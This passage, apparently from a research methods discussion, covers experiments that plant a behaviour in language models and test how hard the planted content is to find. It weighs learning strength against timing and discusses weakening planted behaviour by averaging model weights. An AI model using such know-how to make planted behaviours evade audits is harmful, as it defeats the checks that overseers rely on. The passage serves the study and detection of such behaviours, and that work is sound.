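- If it is still about 4, weak learning doesn't explain the integrated models' small gap, and the conclusion about timing is much safer.
- If it falls to about 0.4, the difference in strength is enough to explain the result, and the experiment gives no evidence about timing.
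- If it falls to 2, strength could account for about 2 of the 3.6 doublings between the narrow and integrated models, leaving 1.6 for timing and dilution.

Wang and colleagues describe a way to weaken a planted behaviour without further training, by taking a weighted average of the original and planted models' weights. The closer the average is to the original model, the weaker the behaviour. But averaging also shrinks the changes that planting made to the weights, which could itself make the content harder to find, so researchers should check the result against models trained on fewer examples.

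If the mismatch ran the other way, with the integrated models at 80% and the narrow ones at 30%, the case for timing would be stronger, because the integrated content would be harder to find even though the models had learned it better. A non-significant difference in expression rates doesn't show that the rates match. Researchers should also set a margin for expression rates, such as 5 percentage points, and check that the 90% interval for the difference between recipes lies within it.
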